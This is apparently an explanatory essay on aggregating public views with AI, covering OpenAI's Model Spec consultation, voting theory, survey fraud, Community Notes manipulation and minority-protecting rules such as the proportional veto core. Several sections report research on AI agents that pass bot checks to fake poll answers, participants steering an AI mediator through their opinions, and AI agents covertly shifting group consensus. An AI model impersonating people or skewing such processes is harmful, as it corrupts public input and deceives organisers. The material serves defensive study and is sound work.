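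An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this model, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

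OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Company staff then reviewed the proposals. Participants never voted on them, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted the final wording.

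Two summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe what happened to the main proposals. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic. It rejected more tailored political content, which many participants wanted, because it could be used to target individuals on a large scale. It also postponed allowing erotica for adults, despite considerable support, until it had better safeguards. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the Model Spec update of 12 September 2025 included improvements based on public input.

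The company could decline any proposal, so the process was a consultation, and the changes it adopted were closer to its existing policy than the ones it declined. Still, there are good reasons not to let 1,000 people who judged isolated examples decide how to handle mass political manipulation.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released data on the reasons behind people's choices. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes about 15,000 criteria for judging responses to 986 prompts. Some of the criteria were written in advance, and participants wrote the others. The full version includes criteria that conflict, while a shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. The researchers say the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

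One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The short version leaves out both demands. Another prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. For this one, the short version includes instructions to avoid personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would see that affirmation as an opinion, so a list can favor one side even after researchers have checked it for conflicts.

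In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on either version correctly predicted a person's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time, and matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. A score can therefore describe the crowd's views fairly well but predict an individual's preferences poorly.

The full version's scoring formula also affects whose views count. It multiplies a criterion's average rating, which can range from −10 to 10, by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant wrote a criterion, no one else rated it, so a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 gets the same score as one that 16 people rated 5 on average.

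In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was investing in public feedback of this kind. In its release notes for the August 2026 update to the Model Spec, it did not attribute any change to such feedback.

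## How the result can be manipulated

People can change a collective result without changing anyone's mind. Participants can misreport their views, one person can pose as many people, and groups can coordinate their ratings. The organiser can also strongly influence the result by choosing the questions, options and AI models.

### Participants who misreport their views

Suppose 100 people use instant runoff to choose among the three laws on assisted dying. Forty-one rank them broad, narrow, ban, and 30 rank them ban, narrow, broad. The other 29 put the narrow law first, and 17 of them prefer the broad right to the ban. If everyone votes honestly, the rule eliminates the narrow law, and the broad right beats the ban by 58 to 42.

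One supporter of the ban can prevent this by ranking the narrow law first. The ban then has 29 first choices and the narrow law has 30, so the rule eliminates the ban instead. Its 29 votes pass to the narrow law, which wins by 59 to 41. By giving a false ranking, this voter gets their second favourite law instead of their least favourite.

Switching to another voting rule would not remove the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to every rule that picks one winner from any set of rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, either one person always decides the result or someone can sometimes get an outcome they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

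The proof resembles that of Arrow's theorem. Suppose nobody can gain by lying, and A wins. One person then changes their ranking but keeps every option that was below A below it. A must still win, because if another option, B, won instead, someone could gain by lying. If this person originally ranked B above A, they would have gained by falsely submitting the new ranking. If they ranked B below A, they still do, so someone whose honest ranking was the new one would gain by submitting the old one. A's victory therefore depends only on which options each person places below A. This is close to Arrow's independence condition, and a similar argument then shows that one person must be a dictator.

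With only two options, nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less. Taking the median answer also gives people no reason to lie if their preferences are single-peaked. Drawing one ballot at random and following it gives them no reason to lie whatever their preferences, but a view held by one person in 100 then has a 1% chance of becoming law.

The theorem doesn't show that manipulation is easy. The voter in the example needed to know the count almost exactly. If 21 of the 29 supporters of the narrow law had preferred the ban to the broad right, the ban would have won an honest vote by 51 to 49, and the false ranking would have prevented that win. An organiser can make such calculations harder by keeping running totals private until voting ends.

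Manipulating an average takes much less knowledge. Suppose three people rate the narrow law 6 out of 10 and the broad right 5, while two people rate the narrow law 4 and the broad right 9. The broad right wins on average, 6.6 to 5.2. Each of the three rates the narrow law only one point higher than the broad right, but could widen that gap to ten points by rating the narrow law 10 and the broad right 0. If all three do so, the narrow law wins by 7.6 to 3.6. If the other two respond by rating the narrow law 0 and the broad right 10, the narrow law still wins, by 6 to 4.

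With two options, people do best by exaggerating their ratings, whatever others do. But once everyone exaggerates, the ratings show only which option each person prefers, and the result matches a majority vote. The organiser loses the information about strength of feeling that the ratings were meant to collect. The fixed budget in quadratic voting discourages exaggeration, although people can still gain by saving credits for issues where the vote will be close.

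When an AI mediator drafts the group's statement, a participant can also write an opinion to steer the model. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this on opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments and found that off-the-shelf models were widely vulnerable, especially when a group was evenly split. Screening the opinions and training the models further helped. Members of a real group would have some further protection if they could vote the statement down. A filter can't do much about someone who overstates their opinion to pull the compromise their way, because the text looks the same as an honest strong view.

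### False participants

Someone who answers a survey many times under different names can do more damage than someone who exaggerates. Suppose a poll of 1,600 people puts one candidate ahead of another by 784 to 768, or 49% to 48%. One person could put the second candidate ahead by adding 17 false answers, about 1% of the new total.

If a statement needs a high level of support to pass, a false vote against it has more effect than a false vote for it. Suppose 1,000 people vote and the threshold is 80%. An attacker would need 100 false votes to pass a statement that 78% of them support, but only 26 to block one that 82% support.

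In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) made a similar calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had 1,599 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was leading, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

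Westwood also built an AI agent that could supply such answers. For each survey, the agent received a random age, income, education and other traits, and kept its answers consistent with them. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard questions for catching inattentive people and bots. Instructing it to favour the Republicans raised the share of its answers backing their 2028 presidential candidate from 38% to 97%, but hardly changed the party affiliations it reported. Each survey cost about five cents to complete.

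An attacker can pass the checks in one survey more easily than it can go undetected in a panel that follows its members over time. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that the better panels track each account's history and devices and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. One of these critics works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid surveys, and another used to advise it. Westwood accepts that an attacker would need accounts and have to be selected for the survey, and thinks samples drawn from postal addresses are probably immune.

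Three studies have tried to measure how many answers on real platforms come from AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded copying and pasting and asked people whether they had used an LLM. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests they had first tried on people in person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that used the company's own detection tool.

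| Study | What it counted | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who seemed to use an LLM for written answers | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |
| Prolific's study | Answers that its tool flagged as probably not human | about 16% | under 1% (12 companies combined) |

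Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, does badly in all three, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. The other figures are harder to compare. Xu and Malkin mostly counted real people who had help from an LLM, perhaps only with their grammar, and they compared only about 50 people from each platform. Zhang and colleagues tested 211 people in person and 2.4% failed at least one test, so Prolific's 6% may include few or no AI agents. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check Prolific's tool. Some suspicious answers come from people rather than software. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people in other countries who take surveys for the money, often with little English.

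Suspect answers can bias a result as well as add noise. Xu and Malkin asked how companies that fly drones should handle the data they collect. About 30% of ordinary respondents wanted their data deleted, compared with 11% of those who seemed to have used an LLM. The suspected LLM users were also less likely to support strict data rules. A regulator that counted all the answers equally would have underestimated the demand for privacy.

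Zhang and colleagues also asked independent experts to build agents that could evade their tests. The tests caught every agent whose designer had not seen the tests. An agent built with full knowledge of them was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 fee. The researchers therefore think such agents are unlikely to be common. But that reasoning applies to people who want the fee. Someone who wants to change the result of a national poll could produce 52 false answers for only about $324.

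Faking survey responses with AI agents is also getting cheaper. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. Three used free software on the researchers' own computer, so each survey cost only the electricity. The others cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Written answers distinguished the agents from 3,242 human respondents much better than timing or ratings did. An organiser who uses only tick boxes therefore loses the best evidence of whether a person is answering.

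False participants can also join a discussion. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents took part as ordinary group members and changed what the groups converged on. The groups still agreed strongly, but on more abstract and less informative expressions. Someone who saw only the outcome might not have noticed anything unusual.

### Coordinated groups

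Bridging algorithms are harder to manipulate than simple vote counts because extra votes from one side add little to a statement's score. But Community Notes infers which side an account is on from its past ratings, so someone who controls several accounts can make them look like political opponents and then give a note the same rating from each.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, used X's public data to simulate this kind of attack. They calculated that up to 10.7% of recent notes with below-median helpfulness scores could reach the threshold for display with fewer than ten extra ratings. That figure assumes that the false accounts can take up any position that real raters occupy. It falls to 7% if they can take up only the positions that the researchers' simulated accounts reached. Among notes in the bottom quarter, at most 1% could reach the threshold.

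They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. In effect, the algorithm draws a line through the ratings from one end of the political spectrum to the other, and the note's score depends on the height of the line in the middle. Suppose everyone who has rated a note is on the left and likes it. If someone further left rates it unhelpful, the line slopes upwards towards the right, so it is higher in the middle than before.

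The simulation covered only the core algorithm, so an attacker would probably have less success on the live platform. X also looks for accounts that give similar ratings and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. A displayed note also attracts more ratings, which may lead to its removal. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know these defences well but also have an interest in how secure the system appears.

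As a result of this work, X added another defence. It now also scores each note using only ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if this score differs too much from the usual one. An attacker can't choose which notes X asks about, so if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note costs about $30 without this defence, so in this case it would cost about $3,000.

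X could also defend against manipulation by raising the threshold or requiring more ratings, but this would slow the system down, and many good notes already stall because too few people rate them.

Scores that protect small groups also make statements easier to block. In the earlier Polis example, 33 of the 50 people in the smaller group supported statement Y. If 17 fake participants joined that group and voted against Y, support there would drop below half. A rule that requires a majority in every group would then reject Y, even though 93 of all 167 votes would still be in favour.

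### The organiser's choices

An organiser can change the result by choosing which options to put to the vote, even if everyone answers truthfully. In the first set of 100 rankings of the three laws, 60 people preferred the narrow law to the broad right. If the organiser puts only those two options to a plurality vote, the narrow law wins by 60 to 40. If the organiser adds the ban, 35 of the narrow law's 60 voters choose it instead, and the broad right wins with 40 votes.

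Political scientists call this agenda control. It can also work through the order of votes, as in the earlier cycle, where the option that entered last always won. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that someone who controls the agenda can lead honest voters from any option to any other through a series of majority votes. His proof assumes, among other things, that people judge options along two or more dimensions and that there is no Condorcet winner.

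AI gives the organiser more choices that outsiders rarely see. Suppose a ministry has an LLM summarise a consultation, and each run has an independent 10% chance of producing a summary that the ministry likes. If officials try 20 combinations of prompt and model, they have an 88% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). They could publish that summary and truthfully say that an AI wrote it from the public's answers.

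An AI system can also steer people when nobody intends it to. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 879 people worked in groups, some with an AI facilitator, to divide money among charities. The facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but they changed how the groups split the money between causes. Participants still preferred having a facilitator.

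A small slant in an AI system can grow if the system edits what people write to one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine LLMs to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models tended to shift the opinions the posts expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

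To see what this could do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a model in which people repeatedly update their opinions, partly from their own starting point and partly from what their contacts appear to think. In a simple version, everyone is equally stubborn, influence is evenly balanced, and everyone's posts pass through the same AI system. The eventual shift in average opinion is then

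(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)) × one-off slant

where *λ* is the weight people give to their starting opinion and *m* is the weight the AI system gives to what they wrote. The one-off slant is how far it would move the average if it edited everyone's starting opinion once.

Suppose opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and average 0.5. The AI system gives 90% weight to each person's text and 10% to a position of 1, so its one-off slant is 0.05. If people give 20% weight to their starting opinion, the multiplier is 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 2.86, so average opinion eventually reaches 0.64. The slant grows because people respond to posts the AI system has already shifted, and the system then shifts their responses too.

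In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used the AI editor, opinion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the slant from a single edit. The simulations assumed that these users accepted every AI edit and that the slant stayed the same. Real users might reject edits they disliked or get information from elsewhere, so the simulations show how a slant could spread but don't measure how far opinion has actually moved.

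One line in a prompt can bias a model's output. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on X that uses Grok, xAI's model, to explain other people's posts. They tested it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice. Grok's explanations supported the post's view about 24 percentage points more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones. When the researchers removed a guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant.

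### Comparing the defences

The main defences work against different people, so an organiser needs more than one.

| Defence | Works best against | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | One person answering many times | A verified person who lets AI answer | Loss of privacy |
| Random invitation | Outsiders and coordinated groups | Invited people who misreport their views | Expense, and refusals |
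| Published data and code | Organisers who miscount or hide their choices | False answers already in the data | Attackers can study the system |
| Reruns with other models and prompts | An organiser who picks a convenient output | A slant that the models share | Time and computing |

Identity checks can put honest people off, especially on a subject as sensitive as assisted dying. Westwood warns that puzzles meant to catch AI may also exclude people with less education or those answering in a second language, and more than 16% of the people Zhang and colleagues tested in person failed some of the tests. If 50 of 1,000 answers come from AI, a test might catch all 50 but also fail 16% of the 950 real people. It would then remove 152 real people, about three for every AI agent. The best five tests combined, with an error rate of 2.4%, would remove about 23 real people.

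Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. In Xu and Malkin's study, none of the 50 Prolific users who were asked seemed to have used an LLM, compared with four of the 50 who were not, a difference that could be due to chance. Blocking copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27% still seemed to use an LLM, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) add in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that drawing attention to AI can make honest participants suspicious and change how they behave.

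Random invitation does the most to keep outsiders from influencing the result. If a website accepts anyone, an attacker can submit 17 false answers by creating 17 false accounts. The attacker would need about 17,000 false entries on a register of a million to expect 17 invitations if the organiser invited 1,000 people from it at random. X's new defence applies the same principle to ratings.

Publishing data and code helps outsiders check the organiser's work, but it can also help attackers. Selvam and colleagues found the weakness in Community Notes using data and code that X had published, which would also have helped an attacker exploit it. Zhang and colleagues found that only an agent built with knowledge of their tests could evade all of them, and recommend changing the tests regularly. To allow outside checks without helping bots evade detection, an organiser can publish the question,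 options, voting rule, prompt and model before anyone answers, and keep the tests for bots secret until afterwards. The organiser then can't choose a method after seeing the result each one gives.

Reruns can reveal that a summary depends on the particular prompt used, but agreement between models does not show that they are neutral. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies had largely similar slants. Asking a model for its own opinion is also an unreliable test of neutrality, because these models spoke favourably of atheism when asked directly but tended to shift other people's posts against it.

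It is better to test a model on the task it will perform. Before using an AI mediator, an organiser could give it invented opinions from three supporters and two opponents of assisted dying, then run it again with three opponents and two supporters. If its statements lean further towards the majority in one case than in the other, it probably favours one side.

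## Protecting minorities from the majority

A majority can harm a minority even if everyone votes honestly and the organiser is neutral. Suppose 51 people rank the three laws on assisted dying in the order broad, narrow, ban, and the other 49 rank them in the reverse order. The broad law wins under plurality, instant runoff and the Schulze rule. It also wins the Borda count, with 102 points to 100 for the narrow law and 98 for the ban. Almost half the group gets the law it likes least, although nobody ranks the narrow law last.

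### What Madison, Tocqueville and Mill feared

James Madison argued in *The Federalist 10* (1787) that a majority with unjust aims can turn them into law, while a minority with such aims may "clog the administration" but will be outvoted. In *Federalist 51* (1788) he warned that when a common interest unites a majority, the rights of the minority "will be insecure". His main remedy was a large country, because the more interests a country contains, the less likely the same people are to form the majority on every question. Some of the minorities he worried about were powerful. His examples of wicked projects included abolishing debts and dividing property equally, which would have hurt creditors and the rich.

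In *Democracy in America* (1835), Alexis de Tocqueville asked where someone wronged by the majority could turn for help. He argued that public opinion was the majority's opinion, the legislature obeyed the majority, the executive served it and juries were drawn from it. He did not think Americans often suffered tyranny, but he saw no sure barrier against it.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a majority can oppress people without passing any law, because social disapproval reaches further into daily life than the police do. His worry applies to surveys as well as elections. A ministry that announces a "consensus" on assisted dying puts pressure on people who disagree, even if it never changes the law.

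### Losing a vote, losing every vote and losing a right

These fears concern three different harms. Anyone who votes will sometimes be outvoted, which is not in itself an injustice.

Losing every vote is more serious than losing one. Suppose a town makes ten decisions, each by 60% to 40%. If the sides form at random each time, a resident has about a one in 10,000 chance of losing all ten (0.4¹⁰). If the same people always vote together, 40% of the town lose all ten. Political scientists call such a group a persistent minority. Hajnal (2009), in *Who Loses in American Democracy?*, used exit polls and a sample of mayoral elections to count how often voters from each demographic group backed a losing candidate. African Americans were consistently more likely to lose than other groups. According to Good Authority's *African American voters as superlosers*, Hajnal's explanation is winner-take-all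 elections, cohesive voting among Black Americans and an unusually sharp divide between Black and white voters. African Americans did best in elections to the House of Representatives, which Hajnal attributes to how officials had drawn the districts.

In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that persistent minorities lack political equality even though their votes count equally, because belonging to a large group is itself a form of power.

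A majority can take away a basic right in a single vote. If it bans a small religion's services, having been on the winning side of the last nine decisions does not make up for the loss to the religion's members.

An aggregation rule that receives only rankings has to treat a 51–49 split the same way whether it concerns assisted dying, a library's opening hours or a religious group's freedom to worship in public, even though the harms to the minority differ. Asking how strongly people feel does not solve the problem, since some people may care as much about stopping a religion's services as its members do about holding them.

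A voting rule that tracks past results can at least detect repeated losses. Suppose each person's vote counts for 1/(*w* + 1), where *w* is the number of earlier votes they have won. With fixed blocs of 60 and 40, the majority wins the first decision, but its votes then count for half, and the minority wins the second by 40 to 30. Over five decisions, the majority wins three and the minority two. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) studies rules of this kind. Its requirements include that nobody should go too long without a result they like, and that unanimous decisions should not affect later ones, so that people don't use up influence on matters nobody disputes. But these rules ignore how much is at stake in each decision, so a minority could lose the right to worship and get only a win on parking in return.

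### Four protections and their costs

A constitution can remove some rights from the vote. Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that this is consistent with democracy, because the same equality that entitles people to an equal say also entitles them to basic liberties and an economic minimum. Deciding which rights to protect is difficult. On assisted dying, one side may claim a right to choose how to die and the other a right to life. Somebody, usually a judge, has to decide between them without a vote.

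A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, often two thirds of the votes, to change the law. It favours the status quo, as it did in British Columbia's referendum. If the existing law mistreats a minority, the minority's allies need a supermajority to repeal it. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, add that a threshold counts objections without distinguishing scattered people with mild doubts from a united group that finds the proposal intolerable.

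A maximin rule chooses the option under which the worst-off person fares best. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 10, their second at 5 and their third at 0. Both the broad right and the ban leave someone with 0, while the narrow law gives everyone 5, so the narrow law wins. It would still win if 99 people wanted the broad right and one wanted the ban. Applying the rule requires comparing one person's welfare with another's, which cannot be done from rankings alone.

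The other protection gives each group the power to block options in proportion to its size. The table compares the results when a ban is the current law.

| Protection | 51 want the broad right, 49 the ban | 90 want the broad right, 10 the ban | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority rule) | Broad | Broad | Almost half can get their worst option |
| Rights removed from the vote | Broad, unless it breaches a right | Broad, unless it breaches a right | Somebody has to define the rights |
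| Two thirds needed for change | Ban | Broad | Existing law survives, good or bad |
| Maximin | Narrow | Narrow | One person can outweigh everyone else |
| Proportional blocking | Narrow | Broad | The result depends on the list of options |

With 90 people on one side, maximin gives up a lot of total value by choosing the narrow law, worth 500 points, over the broad right, worth 900. Proportional blocking lets the 90 get the result they want, but it would not help the other ten if a law took away a basic right.

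### The proportional veto core

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed proportional blocking in 1981. Suppose there are *m* options. A coalition containing a share *t* of the voters blocks option *x* if there is a set of options *S* such that

- every member of the coalition prefers every option in *S* to *x*, and
- |*S*|/*m* > 1 − *t*.

The proportional veto core contains the options that no coalition blocks. Larger coalitions find it easier to block an option because they need to agree on a smaller set of better ones. In the 51–49 example, the possible objections are:

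| Option | Coalition | Options it prefers | Share of the list | Share it must exceed | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 49 people | narrow, ban | 67% | 51% | Yes |
| Narrow | 51 people | broad | 33% | 49% | No |
| Narrow | 49 people | ban | 33% | 51% | No |
| Ban | 51 people | broad, narrow | 67% | 49% | Yes |

Only the narrow law is in the core, and this remains true as long as each side has at least 34 people. If the split is 67 to 33, the larger group can block the narrow law and the smaller group can no longer block the broad right, so only the broad right is in the core.

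In this example, a group that pretended to dislike the compromise would get a worse result. If the 51 falsely ranked the narrow law last, they would block it, and the core would then contain only the ban, which they like least. If the 49 did the same, they would be left with the broad right. In other cases, people can gain by misreporting their rankings.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives a simple procedure for finding a winner in the core. In an equivalent version for 100 people, each option starts with 100 points, and everyone removes one point a minute from the option they like least among those left. The last option with any points wins. Here the 51 remove all of the ban's points in just under two minutes, while the other 49 remove 96 points from the broad right. The 51 then start removing points from the narrow law, but the 49 remove the broad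 right's remaining points within five seconds, and the narrow law wins with about 96 points left.

The core is never empty because this procedure always picks an option in it. With three options there are 300 points, so the removals last three minutes. The broad right is the last choice of 49 people, who can remove 147 points in that time. They take points only from the broad right while it lasts, and it has only 100, so it is eliminated before the end. In general, a coalition that can block an option has more than enough points to eliminate it, along with everything its members like less, before the end. The winner is therefore an option that no coalition can block.

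Whether a minority should have this power depends on the decision. Ianovski and Kondratev suggest that a president whom 60% of people oppose would struggle to govern, which is a reason to elect the majority's choice. But a meeting time that suits only the majority could leave the hall half empty, and a peace settlement that 40% of the fighters reject is unlikely to stop the violence.

Protecting a minority can also make people worse off on average. Suppose the three laws lie at 0, 5 and 10 on a line, with 66 people at 0 and 34 at 10. The broad right, at 0, is a total of 340 units away from them and the narrow law, at 5, is 500 away, but the core picks the narrow law. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, analyse a family of rules that range from weak minority protection to the full veto core. At the weak end, the total distance is at worst three times the lowest possible. For the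 core, the worst case is 2*m* − 1 times the lowest possible, where *m* is the number of options, so it rises from five times with three options to 19 times with ten. Surprisingly, stronger minority protection does not improve the worst-case guarantee for the person furthest from the result, whose distance is at most three times the best possible under every rule in the family. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave the reason as an open question.

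Familiar voting rules offer minorities less protection. Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, calculated how large a group must be to guarantee a win for one of its favourites or to exclude the options it dislikes. Instant runoff lets any united majority do both. The veto core, the Borda count and Black's rule (which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner) strike the best balance for minorities. But the Borda count can still give 49% of people their last choice, as the 51–49 example shows.

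The core may also contain several options, in which case the organiser needs another rule to choose among them. Ianovski and Kondratev show that if many people rank a few options at random, the core contains about half the options on average.

### Endless AI-written statements

Blocking power depends on the list of options, so people have a reason to pad the list. Suppose 90 people want the broad right and ten want the ban. With three options, the ten cannot block the broad right. If they add eight reworded versions of the ban, they prefer ten of the eleven options to the broad right. That is 91% of the list, more than the 90% they need to block it. The core then contains only the narrow law.

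A language model can produce endless variations of a statement, so counting options makes little sense. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, from March 2026, replaces the count with the probability that the model would write each statement. A coalition with a share *t* of the people blocks a statement if its members all prefer a set of statements that the model would produce with a probability of more than

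1 − *t* + *ε*

where *ε* is a small allowance. Without the allowance, the core could be empty, since with endless statements there might always be a better one that everyone preferred.

To find a winner, the organiser draws a batch of statements from the model, picks a person at random and strikes out the statement that person likes least. They repeat this with new random picks until one statement is left. The number of statements and judgments needed is roughly proportional to 1/*ε*² and does not depend on the size of the population. The paper proves that no method can do much better in the worst case. For a 95% chance of success with an allowance of 0.1, its formula requires about 10,800 statements. Only 30 are needed for a 95% chance that at least one is good enough, so most of the effort goes into identifying it.

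Far fewer statements were enough in a test where GPT-5 mini simulated 100 voters with varied backgrounds and wrote a statement for each. The researchers used several voting rules to choose winners, using only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. For each winner, they measured the smallest allowance needed to prevent any coalition of the 100 voters from blocking it, so lower figures are better. On abortion, the average was 0.0008 for Ianovski and Kondratev's procedure, 0.0075 for the Borda count, 0.0108 for the Schulze rule and 0.0865 for plurality. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random, which averaged 0.0609.

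Common-ground statements that the model wrote itself did well with a mixed population but badly with an unusual one. When all the voters were conservatives and the model knew only that the topic was abortion, its statements needed an average allowance of 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a random choice. Describing the voters to the model reduced the model's average to 0.11. None of these tests involved real people.

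The paper criticizes the Schulze rule for letting a slim majority override everyone else, which makes it a poor choice for a system meant to find common ground, such as the Habermas Machine. That system's statements gave the minority reasonable weight on average, but this doesn't guarantee any particular group reasonable weight. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that everyone considers interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If 51% of people slightly prefer the insult, the Schulze rule chooses it. Because the rule is resistant to near-copies, it treats the 99 statements as a single option. Under the veto core, the other 49% can easily block the insult.

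This is a serious objection in principle, but in the simulations the Schulze rule's winners fell only about one percentage point short on abortion and less on the other five topics. The veto core has the opposite weakness because it gives more blocking power to people whose preferred position the model writes often. The paper suggests choosing a random participant each time and asking the model to write from that person's point of view. How often a position appears would then reflect how many people hold it, if the model portrays them accurately.

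Many consultations publish a ranked list of statements instead of a single winner. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) extends a group's blocking power to such lists by limiting how many of the statements it opposes can appear near the top. Limiting each statement's position separately would still let several that the group opposes appear there together.

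### Collective consent

Rankings do not show whether people would accept an option. The 49 opponents of the broad right might find it tolerable or consider it a moral disaster. Dong and colleagues (September 2026) ask people which options they accept as well as how they rank them. They aim to decide which options society consents to, which could be all or none, and leave somebody else to choose among those later. This suits questions such as which answers a chatbot may give.

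They propose three reasons for refusing consent: too few people accept the option, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. To protect the minority, they adapt the veto core so that only people who don't accept an option can help block it. If the 49 find the broad right tolerable, it stays; otherwise, they can block it as before.

On its own, this version may allow options that hardly anyone accepts, because the objectors do not agree on enough better ones. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend an "approval-weighted" core, which measures a coalition against the number of people who accept the option instead of the whole population. If 30 people out of 100 reject an option and the other 70 accept it, the 30 count as 30/70, or 43%, instead of 30%. Ten opponents out of 100 would count as 11%, barely more than their actual share. Any option that most people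 reject fails.

They compared these rules on existing data, including OpenAI's CoVal rankings of chatbot responses and a survey on kidney allocation. Requiring only majority acceptance let through at least one option that a united minority should have been able to block in 50 of 319 CoVal cases and 37 of 60 kidney cases. The adapted veto core let through at least one option that fewer than half the people accepted in 52 of the CoVal cases and all 60 kidney cases. The approval-weighted core avoids both faults by design. These comparisons assume that people answer honestly, but someone who wants more blocking power could claim that only their favourite option is acceptable.

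### When a minority blocks justified change

Blocking power also protects people who want to harm others. Suppose a town is considering a ban on racial discrimination by landlords, a weaker ban that exempts small landlords, or no ban. Sixty-six people rank the options in that order, and 34 rank them in reverse. The core contains only the weaker ban. Even if ten of the 66 are tenants whom small landlords turn away, those ten cannot block the weaker ban. A group of ten can block an option only if they prefer more than 90% of the options to it, and these tenants prefer only one of the three.

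A two-thirds rule would do even worse here, because the 34 could prevent any ban at all. The veto core lets them force a compromise but gives the existing law no advantage. Neither rule distinguishes the 34, who want to restrict other people, from the ten, who want equal treatment. That requires a judgment about rights, which the organiser has to make before the vote by leaving out options that would violate someone's basic rights. Without that step, proportional blocking suits disputes over budgets or wording better than disputes over who should be treated as an equal.

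### Whether consensus is desirable

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to making consensus the goal because, she argues, every consensus excludes someone, and calling it reasonable or neutral hides the power behind it. She sees conflicts over values as permanent and thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight for opposing aims but accept each other's right to do so. Her objection is persuasive in the 51–49 example. A ministry could announce that the public had found common ground in the narrow law, although nobody ranked it first and the two sides disagree about whether helping someone to die is wrong.

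Rawls's overlapping consensus covers only basic principles of justice, such as freedom of conscience, and leaves most other questions to ordinary politics. He distinguished it from a truce that lasts only while neither side is strong enough to win. The veto core is closer to a truce, since blocking the broad right takes at least 34 opponents. If people support religious freedom for moral reasons of their own, a religion with 1% of the population is as safe as one with 40%. Mouffe objects that Rawls gets this agreement by counting only doctrines he considers reasonable, which excludes the others from the start.

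Many deliberative democrats do not seek agreement on decisions either. Dryzek and Niemeyer defend meta-consensus, in which people agree on which values are legitimate, which factual claims are credible and what the options are, but may still disagree about what to do. Secular and religious participants could accept that both personal choice and the protection of life deserve weight, yet vote for different laws. The deliberative polls that List and colleagues studied are consistent with this, since participants' rankings became more orderly without general agreement on the best option.

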